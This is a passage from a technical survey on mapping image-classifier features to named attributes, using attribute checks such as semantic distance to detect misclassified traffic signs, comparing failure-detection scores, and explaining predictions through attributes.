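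For traffic signs, SSᵀ is always singular. It has 49 rows, but its rank cannot exceed the number of different prototypes, which is 43. At least six directions in the attribute space therefore have no training data. Because SSᵀ is singular, XXᵀ must be non-singular. XXᵀ is singular if there are fewer images than features, if one feature is an exact linear combination of others, or if some unit outputs zero for every training image.

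Suppose one unit outputs zero on every training image. We can give it any weight along one of the six empty directions without changing either error term. The attributes of the training images stay the same, but an unusual new image that activates the unit gets an arbitrary shift in its attributes, which is a problem because a sanity check matters most for unusual images.

Deleting silent units or adding a small constant to the diagonal of XXᵀ fixes this. The constant has the same effect as a ridge penalty, which Kodirov and colleagues left out because they expected the reconstruction term to keep the weights small. The reconstruction term does this only in the directions that the attribute labels cover.

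Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2023) encountered the problem in *An Integral Projection-Based Semantic Autoencoder for Zero-Shot Learning*, with a variant that appends the attributes to the features. Any gap in the attribute labels then makes both matrices singular, and their results depended heavily on λ.

### One vector per attribute

Many researchers instead fit each attribute separately. For stripes, for example, they collect images with and without stripes and look for a vector v and a constant b such that v·φ + b is positive for striped images and negative for the rest. Such a v is called a concept activation vector. Stacking the vectors as rows again gives a projection matrix. With this approach, it is easy to add an attribute later, and the examples for each attribute can come from a different dataset.

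*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compared several ways to find v. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits v and b so that a sigmoid of v·φ + b predicts the label. A simpler method subtracts the average feature vector of images without the attribute from the average of those with it, and puts the threshold halfway between the two. The difference of averages worked reasonably well with few examples but, unlike logistic regression, did not improve with more, because a single counterexample hardly moves an average.

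Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, compute a vector for each attribute using only images that show it. They replace every non-zero feature with 1, scale each image's feature vector to length one and average the vectors. To find striped images in a new collection, for example, they look for feature vectors at a small angle to the average for stripes.

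The simplest vector has a single non-zero entry, which means reading the attribute from one unit. Some units track an attribute closely, and *Network Dissection* looks for them, but a single unit often captures only part of what a layer contains. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained on physical equations, therefore reports both the best single match for each quantity and a ridge regression on the whole layer.

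For each of 1,000 classes, Gu and Tresp found the unit most often active and raised its activation to 1.5 times the largest in its layer. This raised the probability of the correct class by about one in a million. Keeping only the features that were important according to the class's vector raised the probability by 19 percentage points, while keeping an equally large set of features in shuffled order had almost no effect. This is strong evidence against reading a class from one unit of that layer, though the test used whole classes and not attributes such as "striped".

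One possible reason is that networks represent more attributes than they have units. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network could therefore give each attribute its own direction, with a little interference between them.

### Convolutional masks

A single value for "wheel" doesn't show where the wheel is in the image. Convolutional networks, the most common type in older work on attributes, have a short feature vector at each position of a grid in most of their layers. Applying the same attribute vector at every position, an operation called a 1×1 convolution, gives a map of the attribute across the image.

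*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) uses this kind of projection to find body parts, such as eyes and ankles, from the internal features of two object detectors. The detectors had been trained to recognise people and other objects, but not these parts. Schwalbe et al. left the detectors unchanged and trained one small convolution per body part on their features. A sigmoid turns the convolution's output into values between 0 and 1, and enlarging the result to image size gives a mask for that body part.

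The training labels came from a public dataset in which people had marked joints and eyes as points. Schwalbe and colleagues drew a filled circle around each eye, wrist and ankle, and thick lines along the arms and legs. The circles and lines were as wide as 5% of the person's estimated height.

Quality was measured by set intersection over union (set IoU), which is the total area where the predicted and true masks overlap across all test images, divided by the total area that either mask covers. Two masks of equal size that share half their area score 0.33.

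| Body part | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | EfficientDet D1, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Leg | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Arm | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

These masks are rough compared with the detectors' own boxes around people, which scored 0.81 and 0.68. The labels account for some of the shortfall, since they used circles for ankles and lines for arms instead of the true outlines. But eyes and ankles had circles of the same size, so the labels cannot explain why eyes scored three to five times higher than ankles. The detectors probably represent eyes more clearly. A mask this rough can still show roughly where a body part is, even if it gets the outline wrong.

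Schwalbe and colleagues also needed calibrated mask values, because they used them as degrees of truth in logical rules that monitor the detector. They calibrated the values with a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as uncertain. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights, wider where the training data constrain a weight less, and averages the predictions over that distribution. The calculation is manageable because each mask comes from a single layer with few weights.

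The choice of training loss mattered much more than calibration after training. Calibration made little difference to masks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. On Mask R-CNN, it reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level from 0.146 to 0.140. Two losses that give extra weight to small body parts left far bigger gaps, of 0.62 and 0.88, which calibration reduced only to 0.45 and 0.77.

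The extra weight helps slightly at the default threshold, where the masks averaged 0.26 with Dice, one of these losses, and 0.24 with cross-entropy. But cross-entropy reached 0.30 with a tuned threshold, so it is the better choice when there are labelled images to tune the threshold on.

A single vector per attribute may also be too crude, because a distant bus and a nearby one can activate different features. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) fitted a separate vector to each labelled object and then grouped similar vectors. Some groups corresponded to distance from the camera, and groups containing both buses and trucks showed where the network confused the two. This describes the features better than one vector does, but each attribute then needs several vectors, and someone has to interpret each group.

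### Learning the map from generic images

All of these methods need images labelled with the right attributes, which the owner of a classifier may not have. Yang, Kim and Joo describe LaViSE in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*. It learns the map from a general-purpose dataset, without needing the classifier's original training data, and then applies it to unlabelled images.

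LaViSE replaces the attribute space with a space of word vectors. These are lists of 300 numbers computed from Wikipedia text, arranged so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The training images come with outlined objects. LaViSE takes the features inside each outline and learns to map them to a point v̂ near the vector of the correct word, v_t, and away from every other word in the dataset, v_c. For each wrong word it pays a penalty of

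max(0, 1 − v_t·v̂ + v_c·v̂)

which disappears once the correct word scores higher than the wrong one by at least 1. For new images it lists the nearest words from a vocabulary of 400,000, so it can name things that had no label in training.

Yang and colleagues used the map to describe what individual units, called filters in convolutional networks, respond to. Using one filter's activation alone worked very poorly, so they kept all the filters and gave more weight to those active in the same places. For a common image classifier, human raters accepted the map's top word for 46% of filters and Network Dissection's label for 24%. On another network, with the dataset Network Dissection was designed for, the rates were close, at 74% and 70%.

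Word vectors are harder to use for an attribute check than the traffic-sign space, where each coordinate has a name and a correct value for every class, because no single coordinate of a word vector means anything. Words can also lie close together without meaning the same thing. For example, "football" is near "stadium" and "referee", which often appear in the same picture but are not properties of a ball. The method is therefore better suited to exploring an unfamiliar network than to testing a prediction against a table. Vision-language models place images and texts in one space from the start, so they need no separately trained map.

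### Which layer to read

Brunner and colleagues project the last hidden layer onto attributes. This layer is a natural choice for checking a prediction because the prediction is computed directly from it. But a projection can recover only the information a layer retains, which is mostly what helps with the task the network was trained on.

In a late layer of VGG16, a classifier of everyday photographs, Gu and Tresp's vectors for textures and materials picked out the right images, but their vectors for colours did not. When they gave the network grey versions of its test photographs, its accuracy did not drop much. They concluded that colour is not essential to this network, which seems sound. The layer may still contain colour information, though, because their method ignores how strongly each feature is active, and a different vector might have found it. Colour is more useful to a traffic-sign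 classifier, because it helps distinguish the "no overtaking" sign from the sign that ends the ban.

Early layers are usually worse for attributes that involve whole objects. When Yang and colleagues trained LaViSE on each of the four main blocks of a network, the share of correct words among its top five fell from 23% at the last block to 4% at the first. Even closely related attributes can have different best layers. For example, Schwalbe and colleagues used a later layer for wrists and arms than for eyes and legs. Mikriukov and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by joining vectors from several.

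The same happens in language models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that toxicity and sentiment become clearest in the later layers of a small language model, while truthfulness peaks in the middle. Because the best layer depends on the attribute, choosing layers by hand is laborious. *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) proposes a way to automate the choice.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that the layer where an attribute is easiest to recover need not be where the network represents it. Trying every layer and keeping the one with the highest attribute accuracy may therefore select the layer where the chosen examples differ most in superficial ways. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw signs of this problem in an image classifier. Later layers generally gave more accurate vectors, but in several of them, moving the features in the "dog" direction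 no longer specifically raised the scores of dog breeds.

Earlier layers are also worth considering for sanity checks, because they might still contain evidence of the right class when the last layer's features already fit the wrong one. But attributes predicted from an earlier layer will be less accurate, which will cause more false alarms.

### Whether a projection is good enough

The minimum test of a vector is its accuracy on images not used to fit it. Training accuracy is useless for this, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show. They fitted vectors for 148 kinds of object, using 100 images for each, and every vector separated its training images perfectly because there were far more features than images. On new images, the vectors averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

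Held-out accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In the scene dataset, only 8% of labels mark an attribute as present, so a projection that always predicts "absent" is right 92% of the time. *PhysSAE* uses R², the share of an attribute's variation that the projection accounts for. R² is close to 1 when the attribute is almost exactly a weighted sum of the features, and 0 when the projection does no better than always predicting the average.

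A flexible enough map might learn the attribute by itself instead of finding it in the features. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes shrinking the map step by step as a control for this. If the map stays accurate with far fewer parameters, the information was probably in the features already.

None of these tests shows that the projection has found the right attribute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of the approach, since such maps detect correlations and depend on carefully chosen examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how serious the problem can be. They trained a vector for "horse", collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them, and trained a second vector on those pictures in place of the horse pictures. The second vector could still identify pictures of horses, presumably from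 the grass and fences around them. Across all 148 objects, vectors trained this way were right 74% of the time, only 7 percentage points less than vectors trained on pictures of the objects themselves.

Cutting the objects out and pasting them onto random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of ordinary vectors from 83% to 55%, barely above guessing. Some of that drop may have occurred because the pasted pictures look unnatural. But accuracy fell much less for vectors trained with outlines of the objects, from 73% to 61% in the best version, so the ordinary vectors' reliance on the background clearly caused part of the drop.

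Traffic-sign photographs are cropped closely, so a projection has little background to rely on, but the attributes are correlated. All the blue signs in the dataset are round, for example, so a projection could score perfectly on "blue" by detecting round signs with arrows. Recolouring some test signs would reveal this, because only the colour attribute should change. It would not show whether the network itself uses the colour.

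The rarer the classifier's errors, the more accurate the projection must be. The traffic-sign classifier was right on 99.27% of 12,630 test images, so it made about 92 errors. If the projection gets each of the five attribute groups right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets all five right on only 95% of images. A check that requires a perfect match would then reject more than 600 correct predictions to catch at most 92 wrong ones. To reduce false alarms to the number of errors, the projection would have to get each group right about 99.85% of the time.

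Even that would not be enough, because average accuracy depends very little on those 92 images. A projection could give the right attributes for every correctly classified sign and, for each misclassified one, give the attributes of the class that the network wrongly predicted. Its accuracy would be above 99%, but the check would not catch a single error. Attribute accuracy should therefore be measured separately on the misclassified images.

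## Testing whether the attributes fit the predicted class

For each traffic-sign image, the projection gives 49 numbers, one for each attribute value in the table. Brunner and colleagues use them to test the classifier's prediction in two ways. The configuration check looks for a real sign with the same combination of attributes. Semantic distance measures how far the attributes are from those of the predicted sign.

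### The configuration check

The check has three steps:

1. Multiply the image's feature vector by the projection matrix to get its attribute vector.
2. In each attribute group, keep the value with the largest number. If the number group contains 0.6 for "60", 0.5 for "80" and 0 for everything else, keep "60".
3. Look for the resulting combination among the 43 prototypes. If it is not there, reject the prediction.

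Keeping the largest value in each group always selects exactly one attribute. For example, it selects one colour even if two were almost tied or none was clearly present.

For the confused overtaking signs, the result was "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number". This differs from each of the two signs in one group, from "no overtaking" in the line and from "end of no overtaking" in the colour. The check therefore detects the error but cannot correct it, because the table doesn't show whether the colour or the line was misread. To correct any single misreading, every pair of signs would have to differ in at least three groups, so that a combination with one mistake would still be closest to the right sign.

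Brunner and colleagues looked at the photographs and found red fringes around the edges, a lens effect called chromatic aberration that was mostly absent from the training images. They concluded that the fringes had probably activated units that respond to red, and suggested adding similar images to the training data. The explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain the network to confirm it.

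### Comparing with the predicted sign

The lookup does not use the classifier's predicted sign. If the classifier predicts "speed limit 80" but the attributes match "speed limit 60", the check still accepts the prediction because that combination of attributes is in the table. Comparing the attributes with the prototype of the predicted class avoids this.

Suppose the classifier labels a "speed limit 60" sign as "speed limit 80". The two tests then give these results:

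| Attributes read from the network | Sign they match | Lookup among all signs | Comparison with "speed limit 80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| round, red, not crossed out, number, 60 | the true one | accept | reject |
| round, red, not crossed out, number, 50 | a third one | accept | reject |
| triangular, red, not crossed out, number, 80 | none | reject | reject |
| round, red, not crossed out, number, 80 | the predicted one | accept | accept |

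The comparison rejects every prediction that the lookup rejects, because the predicted sign's prototype is in the table. The comparison also causes more false alarms. If the classifier correctly predicts "speed limit 60" but the projection misreads the number as another speed limit, the comparison rejects the prediction even though the lookup accepts it.

Brunner and colleagues do not report how many errors the lookup caught or how many correct predictions it rejected. The overtaking signs show that the lookup can work, but all the measured results are for semantic distance.

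### Semantic distance

Semantic distance is a graded version of the comparison with the predicted sign. Let s be the attribute vector of the image and s_y the prototype of the predicted class y. Then

d = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (s · s_y) / (||s|| ||s_y||)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they point in the same direction, d is 0, and if they are at right angles, d is 1. A system using this score rejects a prediction when d exceeds a threshold ε.

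For ideal attribute vectors, which contain only zeros and ones, d depends only on the number of groups that differ. Each vector has five ones, so its length is √5, and the product s · s_y is the number of groups that agree. If m groups differ, d = 1 − (5 − m)/5 = m/5. For example, the ideal vector for "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number" differs from each of the two overtaking signs in one group, so its distance from each is 0.2.

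Real attribute vectors contain values between 0 and 1. If the other four groups are perfect, the earlier reading with 0.6 for "60" and 0.5 for "80" has a semantic distance of 0.04 from "speed limit 60" and 0.06 from "speed limit 80". The configuration check would treat this reading as a clear "60", but the small gap between the two distances reflects some of the uncertainty.

However, the distance doesn't show which attributes are in doubt. Suppose another image has all five correct values at 1 and the other 44 at 0.1. It is also 0.04 from "speed limit 60", although it doesn't particularly resemble an 80. Measuring the distance to the next closest sign would separate the two cases, since the second image is 0.21 from "speed limit 80" and the first only 0.06. Trust Score, a method that Gogulapati describes, makes a similar comparison using distances between feature vectors. Brunner and colleagues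 used only the distance to the predicted class.

### The traffic-sign experiment

Brunner and colleagues compared semantic distance with three other confidence scores on the 12,630 test images of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Their classifier, a small network with six convolutional layers and one further hidden layer, misclassified about 92 of these images.

Brunner and colleagues used Monte-Carlo Dropout, running the network 100 times with random units switched off and taking the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The method is named after dropout, a training technique that switches off random units to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one.

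Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the image's feature vector is from those of the closest training images. If the distance is large, the image is unusual and the prediction is less certain. The last score was ordinary softmax confidence.

| Score | Work per image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monte-Carlo Dropout | 100 runs of the network | highest AUROC |
| Semantic distance | one run and a projection onto 49 attributes | close second |
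| Nearest-neighbour distance | one run and a search through the training images | slightly lower |
| Softmax confidence | one run | very good at first, but missed the last errors at every threshold |

Semantic distance takes much less computation than the two other alternatives to softmax. It needs one run of the network instead of 100. Its projection multiplies the feature vector by 49 rows of weights, while a simple nearest-neighbour search compares that vector with 39,209 stored vectors, about 800 times as many. Faster search methods narrow this gap but still take more computation than the projection.

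Softmax confidence missed the last errors because their confidence was 1.0, the maximum. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to softmax's known tendency toward overconfidence. Rounding may also have contributed. In exact arithmetic, a softmax output never reaches 1, because every class gets a positive share. But computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, and with two classes, a lead of about 17 in the logits is enough for the result to round to 1. If some wrong predictions and many correct ones all have a confidence of exactly 1, no threshold can separate them. Using more digits, or the logit lead itself, would break such ties and might have improved the softmax result.

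Brunner and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept at a conference workshop in June 2019, and its evidence is limited. They tested one network on one dataset. With about 92 errors, moving one error from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 1.1 percentage points, so a few images could account for a small difference between two scores.

Some of Brunner and colleagues' choices may also have favoured semantic distance. The inventors of nearest-neighbour distance recommend retraining the classifier with an additional loss term, and reported high performance only with that step. Brunner and colleagues left it out because they wanted methods that work on an unmodified network. Monte-Carlo Dropout did not have this disadvantage, because they had trained the network with dropout, as the method requires. They also set the autoencoder's λ to 0.1 because it worked well,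 but they mention no images other than the training and test sets. If they chose this value using the test images, semantic distance had a slight advantage.

The experiment also does not show whether the meaning of the attributes helped to detect errors. The projection in effect scores the 43 classes a second time, so semantic distance partly measures whether two linear classifiers agree. Replacing the table with random attributes could test this, because it would keep the second set of scores but remove the meaning. If the random table detected errors equally well, the named attributes would be useful only for explaining the alarms to people.

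### Why most alarms can be false

When errors are rare, even a good check raises mostly false alarms. The traffic-sign classifier made about 92 wrong predictions and 12,538 correct ones. A check that rejects 5% of the correct predictions raises about 627 false alarms. Even if it catches every error, only 92 of its 719 alarms, or 13%, point to wrong predictions.

| Share of correct predictions rejected | False alarms | Real alarms, if the check catches every error | Real alarms, if it catches half |
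|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 627 | 13% | 7% |
| 1% | 125 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 13 | 88% | 78% |

Even if the projection is 99% accurate in each attribute group, a strict comparison with the predicted sign could have a false alarm rate as high as 5%.

AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how rare the errors are. At the same false alarm rate, a larger share of the alarms are real when the classifier is less accurate. Gogulapati's classifier of small photographs made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Rejecting 5% of its correct predictions would cause 465 false alarms, so about 60% of the alarms would be real if all 708 errors were caught.

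Whether 627 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to look at each rejected image, most of that work is wasted, and people may stop taking the alarms seriously. But a car's camera usually captures a sign several times as the car approaches, so discarding one picture may do little harm. If the check catches 80% of the errors at a 5% false alarm rate, the system rejects about 6% of the images and accepts 11,929 predictions, of which 18 are wrong. The error rate among accepted predictions falls from 0.73% to 0.15%.

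The tester must also choose the threshold ε. Brunner and colleagues compared the scores across all thresholds without choosing one. Choosing a threshold requires labelled images that were not used for training, and 1,000 new traffic-sign images would contain only about seven errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of accepted predictions are wrong, the tester would need about 3,000 accepted images without a single error. Gogulapati had a milder form of this problem. With 250 labelled images, he could not certify an error rate below 5% for any threshold on the distance to the predicted class's average.

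### Coherent and incoherent errors

An error is incoherent if the attributes conflict with the predicted class, and coherent if they fit it. An attribute check can detect only incoherent errors. The errors on the overtaking signs were incoherent because the attribute "crossed out" contradicts the predicted class "no overtaking". If a blurred "80" becomes a "60" early in the network, the error is coherent because the attributes also fit "60".

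Both kinds of error arise because the prediction and the attributes come from the same feature vector. In a coherent error, the feature vector resembles those of correctly classified images of the predicted class. The projection was fitted on such images, so it returns that class's attributes. In an incoherent error, the feature vector mixes properties of several classes, and the output layer and the projection weight those properties differently. The output layer scored "no overtaking" highest despite the line through the sign, while the projection still detected the line.

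Shin and Kim describe the same limitation in their method, which compares part of an image's feature vector with those of training images from the predicted class. If an image's features are typical of the wrong class, the comparison doesn't reveal the error. The method still improved on softmax confidence for ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard to classify, because many of the misclassified images had features that were unusual for the predicted class. To catch the remaining errors, they suggest adding information from other sources, such as the image itself. For a speed limit, these sources might include a digital map or a second camera.

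The classes that a classifier is most likely to confuse also tend to have similar attributes, which makes these errors harder to detect. If the classifier predicts "speed limit 80" and the attributes perfectly match the true "speed limit 60", the semantic distance is only 0.2. Confusing "speed limit 60" with the warning sign for children would give 0.6, but a classifier that is right more than 99% of the time will rarely do that. A threshold low enough to catch confusions between speed limits may therefore reject many correct predictions with slightly noisy attributes.

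The share of errors that are coherent, meaning that the attributes fit the wrongly predicted class, depends on the classifier, the layer and the images. An attacker may also alter an image specifically to make its attributes fit the wrong class. Brunner and colleagues do not say how many of the 92 errors are coherent. Counting those whose attributes exactly match the predicted sign would show how many the strict comparison misses.

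### Softmax confidence in later benchmarks

Softmax confidence has done better in later comparisons than in the traffic-sign experiment. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* tested a range of scores on several datasets and under realistic changes to the images, and none consistently beat softmax confidence. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose their own attribute-based score, also call it the most robust existing score. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on six types of medical imaging and also found none that consistently beat it. Methods that improved calibration or recognised unfamiliar images did not necessarily detect more errors on familiar ones.

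Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four sets of small photographs. Scores computed from the output probabilities were best at detecting errors on ordinary test images, on both types of network they tested. Scores based on the features did well at recognising images that belong to none of the classes. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, these scores became more competitive as the images became less like the training data. An attribute check might likewise be more useful for detecting an unfamiliar object than a confusion between two known signs.

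Nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well as the best methods on traffic signs, but much worse in Shin and Kim's tests. They measured how well 20 scores detected the errors of classifiers with 1,000 classes. The table gives the average AUROC over 77 sets of altered or unusual images for three of these classifiers.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
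| Trust Score | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Shin and Kim's method, which includes softmax confidence | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

On two of the classifiers, nearest-neighbour distance was barely better than guessing or no better at all. A high rank on one small network is therefore weak evidence that a score, including semantic distance, will work elsewhere.

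Shin and Kim also show why a score should be tested together with softmax confidence. On ViT-B/16, measuring a feature distance only to training images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised its AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. Once they combined the distance with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax already contained most of the same information. Semantic distance also compares an image with its predicted class, so softmax may already contain much of the information behind its success on traffic signs.

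Rankings of confidence scores also depend on the measure. Many benchmarks use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all coverages. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a few very confident errors can dominate AURC. In one of its examples, a score based on Monte-Carlo Dropout had a better AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors, because a few of the rival's errors, out of 446, were very confident ones on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

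They propose a measure called AUGRC, which averages the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. For a classifier with accuracy a, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best of 13 scores on five of six datasets. AUGRC also depends strongly on the classifier's accuracy. The traffic-sign classifier would have an AUGRC of 0.37% even if it accepted predictions at random. Gogulapati's less accurate classifier has a worse AUGRC of 0.76% with softmax confidence, despite an AUROC of 92%. The tasks differ in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that reducing errors can improve safety more than detecting them better.

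Softmax confidence works poorly on some networks, but the logits often contain enough information to fix it. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested more than 20 adjustments on 84 classifiers. After the best adjustment, confidence scores distinguished correct predictions from errors about equally well for classifiers with similar accuracy, including some whose original scores had done so very poorly. These adjustments don't need an attribute table, so an attribute check should have to improve on the adjusted score, not just the raw one.

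Another possible check is to repeat a prediction on slightly changed images. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur, and measured how stable the prediction was. Across 201 evaluations on unaltered test sets, this stability measure detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

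They explain this result with an inequality. If the highest logit exceeds the second highest by γ, a change to the image can alter the prediction only if it moves the logit vector by at least γ/√2. A prediction therefore changes either because the gap was small, which is already visible in the original output, or because the logits moved far. Among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 51.5%.

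Stability did add information when images contained certain kinds of noise, which make softmax confidence misleading. It did not help with other kinds of change. Kalita and Singh also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues on medical images under changed conditions, in which no score was best in every case.

To test semantic distance in the same way, a researcher could group predictions by their lead in the logits and check whether semantic distance still separates right predictions from wrong ones within each group. Brunner and colleagues compared the scores only with each other, so their result does not show whether attributes reveal errors that the classifier's own output does not.

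## Giving reasons for predictions and mistakes

Unlike a low softmax confidence, attributes can give a hint of what went wrong with a prediction, because a person can read them and compare them with the image. Researchers have used attributes to explain both correct predictions and mistakes.

### Four ways to explain one prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red bird "cardinal", with "pine grosbeak" as its second choice. Male pine grosbeaks are also red, but they have a black beak, white bars on their wings and no crest. A projection might give these values for the photograph:

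| Attribute | Value in the photograph | Cardinal prototype | Pine grosbeak prototype | Value × difference between prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crested head | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Red beak | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 |
| White wing bars | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Black beak | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

A description lists the attributes with high values, here "red body, crested head, red beak". It is easy to compare with the photograph, but it doesn't explain why the classifier preferred one species to the other. The red body, which has the highest value, fits both species.

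A contrastive explanation keeps only the attributes that separate the predicted class from its rival. The last column of the table multiplies each value by the difference between the two prototypes. This removes the red body, and the explanation becomes "a cardinal rather than a pine grosbeak, because of the crest and the red beak".

A counter-attribute is an attribute that the rival class should have and the image lacks. The black beak is the clearest one here, since a pine grosbeak should have a value of 1 and the photograph has only 0.1. A person can check the explanation "not a pine grosbeak, because the beak isn't black" by looking at the beak. If it is black, the prediction is probably wrong.

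*Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad, 2020) finds counter-attributes by making a small, calculated change to an image's pixels that pushes the classifier into another class. The method then selects the attribute whose value now most exceeds the original class's prototype. If the change raised "black beak" from 0.1 to 0.8 and "white wing bars" from 0.2 to 0.5, the method would choose the black beak.

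The method can also show the real photograph from the other class whose attributes are closest to those of the changed image. It matched a male mallard with a male red-breasted merganser, and a female mallard with a female one. A random merganser might have differed in sex as well as species, which would make the relevant differences harder to see.

An attribute's weighted contribution shows how much of the class score comes from that attribute. Suppose that, in the cardinal score, "crested head" has a weight of 3 and "red body" and "red beak" each have a weight of 1. Their contributions are then 2.4, 0.9 and 0.7. If the total score is 10, the crest accounts for 24% of it, the body for 9% and the beak for 7%, and the remaining 60% is unexplained.

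If the classifier's output layer ignored crests, the weighted contribution would change because it depends on that layer's weights, but the description, the contrast and the table-based counter-attribute would stay the same.

### Splitting a class score into attributes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, describe a way to compute weighted contributions for an existing classifier. The score of class k is w_k · φ plus a constant, where φ is the feature vector and w_k is that class's row of weights in the output layer. They split w_k into attribute vectors:

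w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + … + s_n q_n + r

Each q_i is a vector for one attribute, fitted with logistic regression and scaled to length one, and s_i is its weight. The residual r is the part of w_k that the attributes do not account for. Taking the dot product of both sides with φ splits the score into s_i (q_i · φ) from each attribute i and r · φ from the residual.

Zhou and colleagues use 660 objects and parts from the Broden dataset as attributes. For each class, they add one attribute at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual. They allow only positive weights, because people find "sofa" easier to understand than "not sofa". This rules out counter-attributes, so if the lack of a black beak raises the cardinal score, that effect ends up in the residual.

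The method can also show where in the image each contribution comes from. In the networks used, φ is an average over image positions, so each contribution can be split by position and shown as a map.

For one photograph that a network classified as a living room, the wall contributed 25% of the score, the sofa 9% and the table 6%, with a residual of 40%. In other cases, VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk partly because of "airplane", and a market partly because of "sofa". It may have been right for the wrong reasons, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

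The contributions always add up to the score, whatever attribute vectors the method starts with, because the residual absorbs the rest. So the first thing to check is the size of the residual. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, it averaged 65.9% on scene photographs, so a list of the top three attributes can look complete while covering well under half of the score. A longer list might help, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may use some things that people have no word for.

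### Tracing a mistake to its cause

An explanation of a wrong prediction can suggest what to fix. In the traffic-sign study, "red" appeared among the attributes of signs with no red, and Brunner and colleagues linked this error to red lens fringes that were mostly absent from the training images.

This is still a hypothesis, and "red" could be a result of the confusion instead of its cause. The projection in effect adds up class prototypes, so blur that made the features resemble "no overtaking" would also raise the value of "red".

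An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A lens produces colour fringes when it focuses colours at slightly different places, so a tester can imitate them by shifting the red channel of an image by a pixel or two. If fringes cause the error, shifting the red channel in correctly classified "end of no overtaking" signs should raise the value of "red" and produce the same error. Shifting the blue channel by the same amount should do so much less often. Realigning the channels in the misclassified photographs should correct the predictions, and retraining on images with added fringes should reduce these errors more than retraining on blurred ones.

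In *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) examined a bird classifier's mistakes by contrasting an explanation for the predicted species with one for the true species. They collected 9,649 phrases, such as "orange beak", from captions of the photographs in CUB. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they worked out which phrases tend to accompany the photographs that activate it. For each explanation, they weighted each unit by its activation and its weight for the class, then put the five highest-scoring phrases into a sentence of the form "This is a … because it has …".

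The sentences pointed to three different kinds of problem:

- The network labelled a tree sparrow as a chipping sparrow, and the main phrase that set the wrong species apart was "long tail". The useful differences are a reddish stripe through the eye instead of a black one, a spot on the breast and a two-coloured bill. Guo and colleagues found that missing such details was the most common source of errors.
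- It labelled a seaside sparrow as a blue grosbeak because of a "blue head" and a "brown and blue crown". They blamed the poor quality of the photograph.
- It labelled a yellow-bellied flycatcher as a yellow warbler, citing a yellow crown and head. A bird expert agreed with the network. About 4% of the labels in CUB are wrong, and this was one of them.

Each problem needs a different fix, such as training that emphasises fine details, training on poor photographs, or correcting the labels. Outside evidence confirms only the diagnosis of incorrect labels. The diagnosis of poor image quality needs the same kind of test as the lens fringes.

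### Specification sheets

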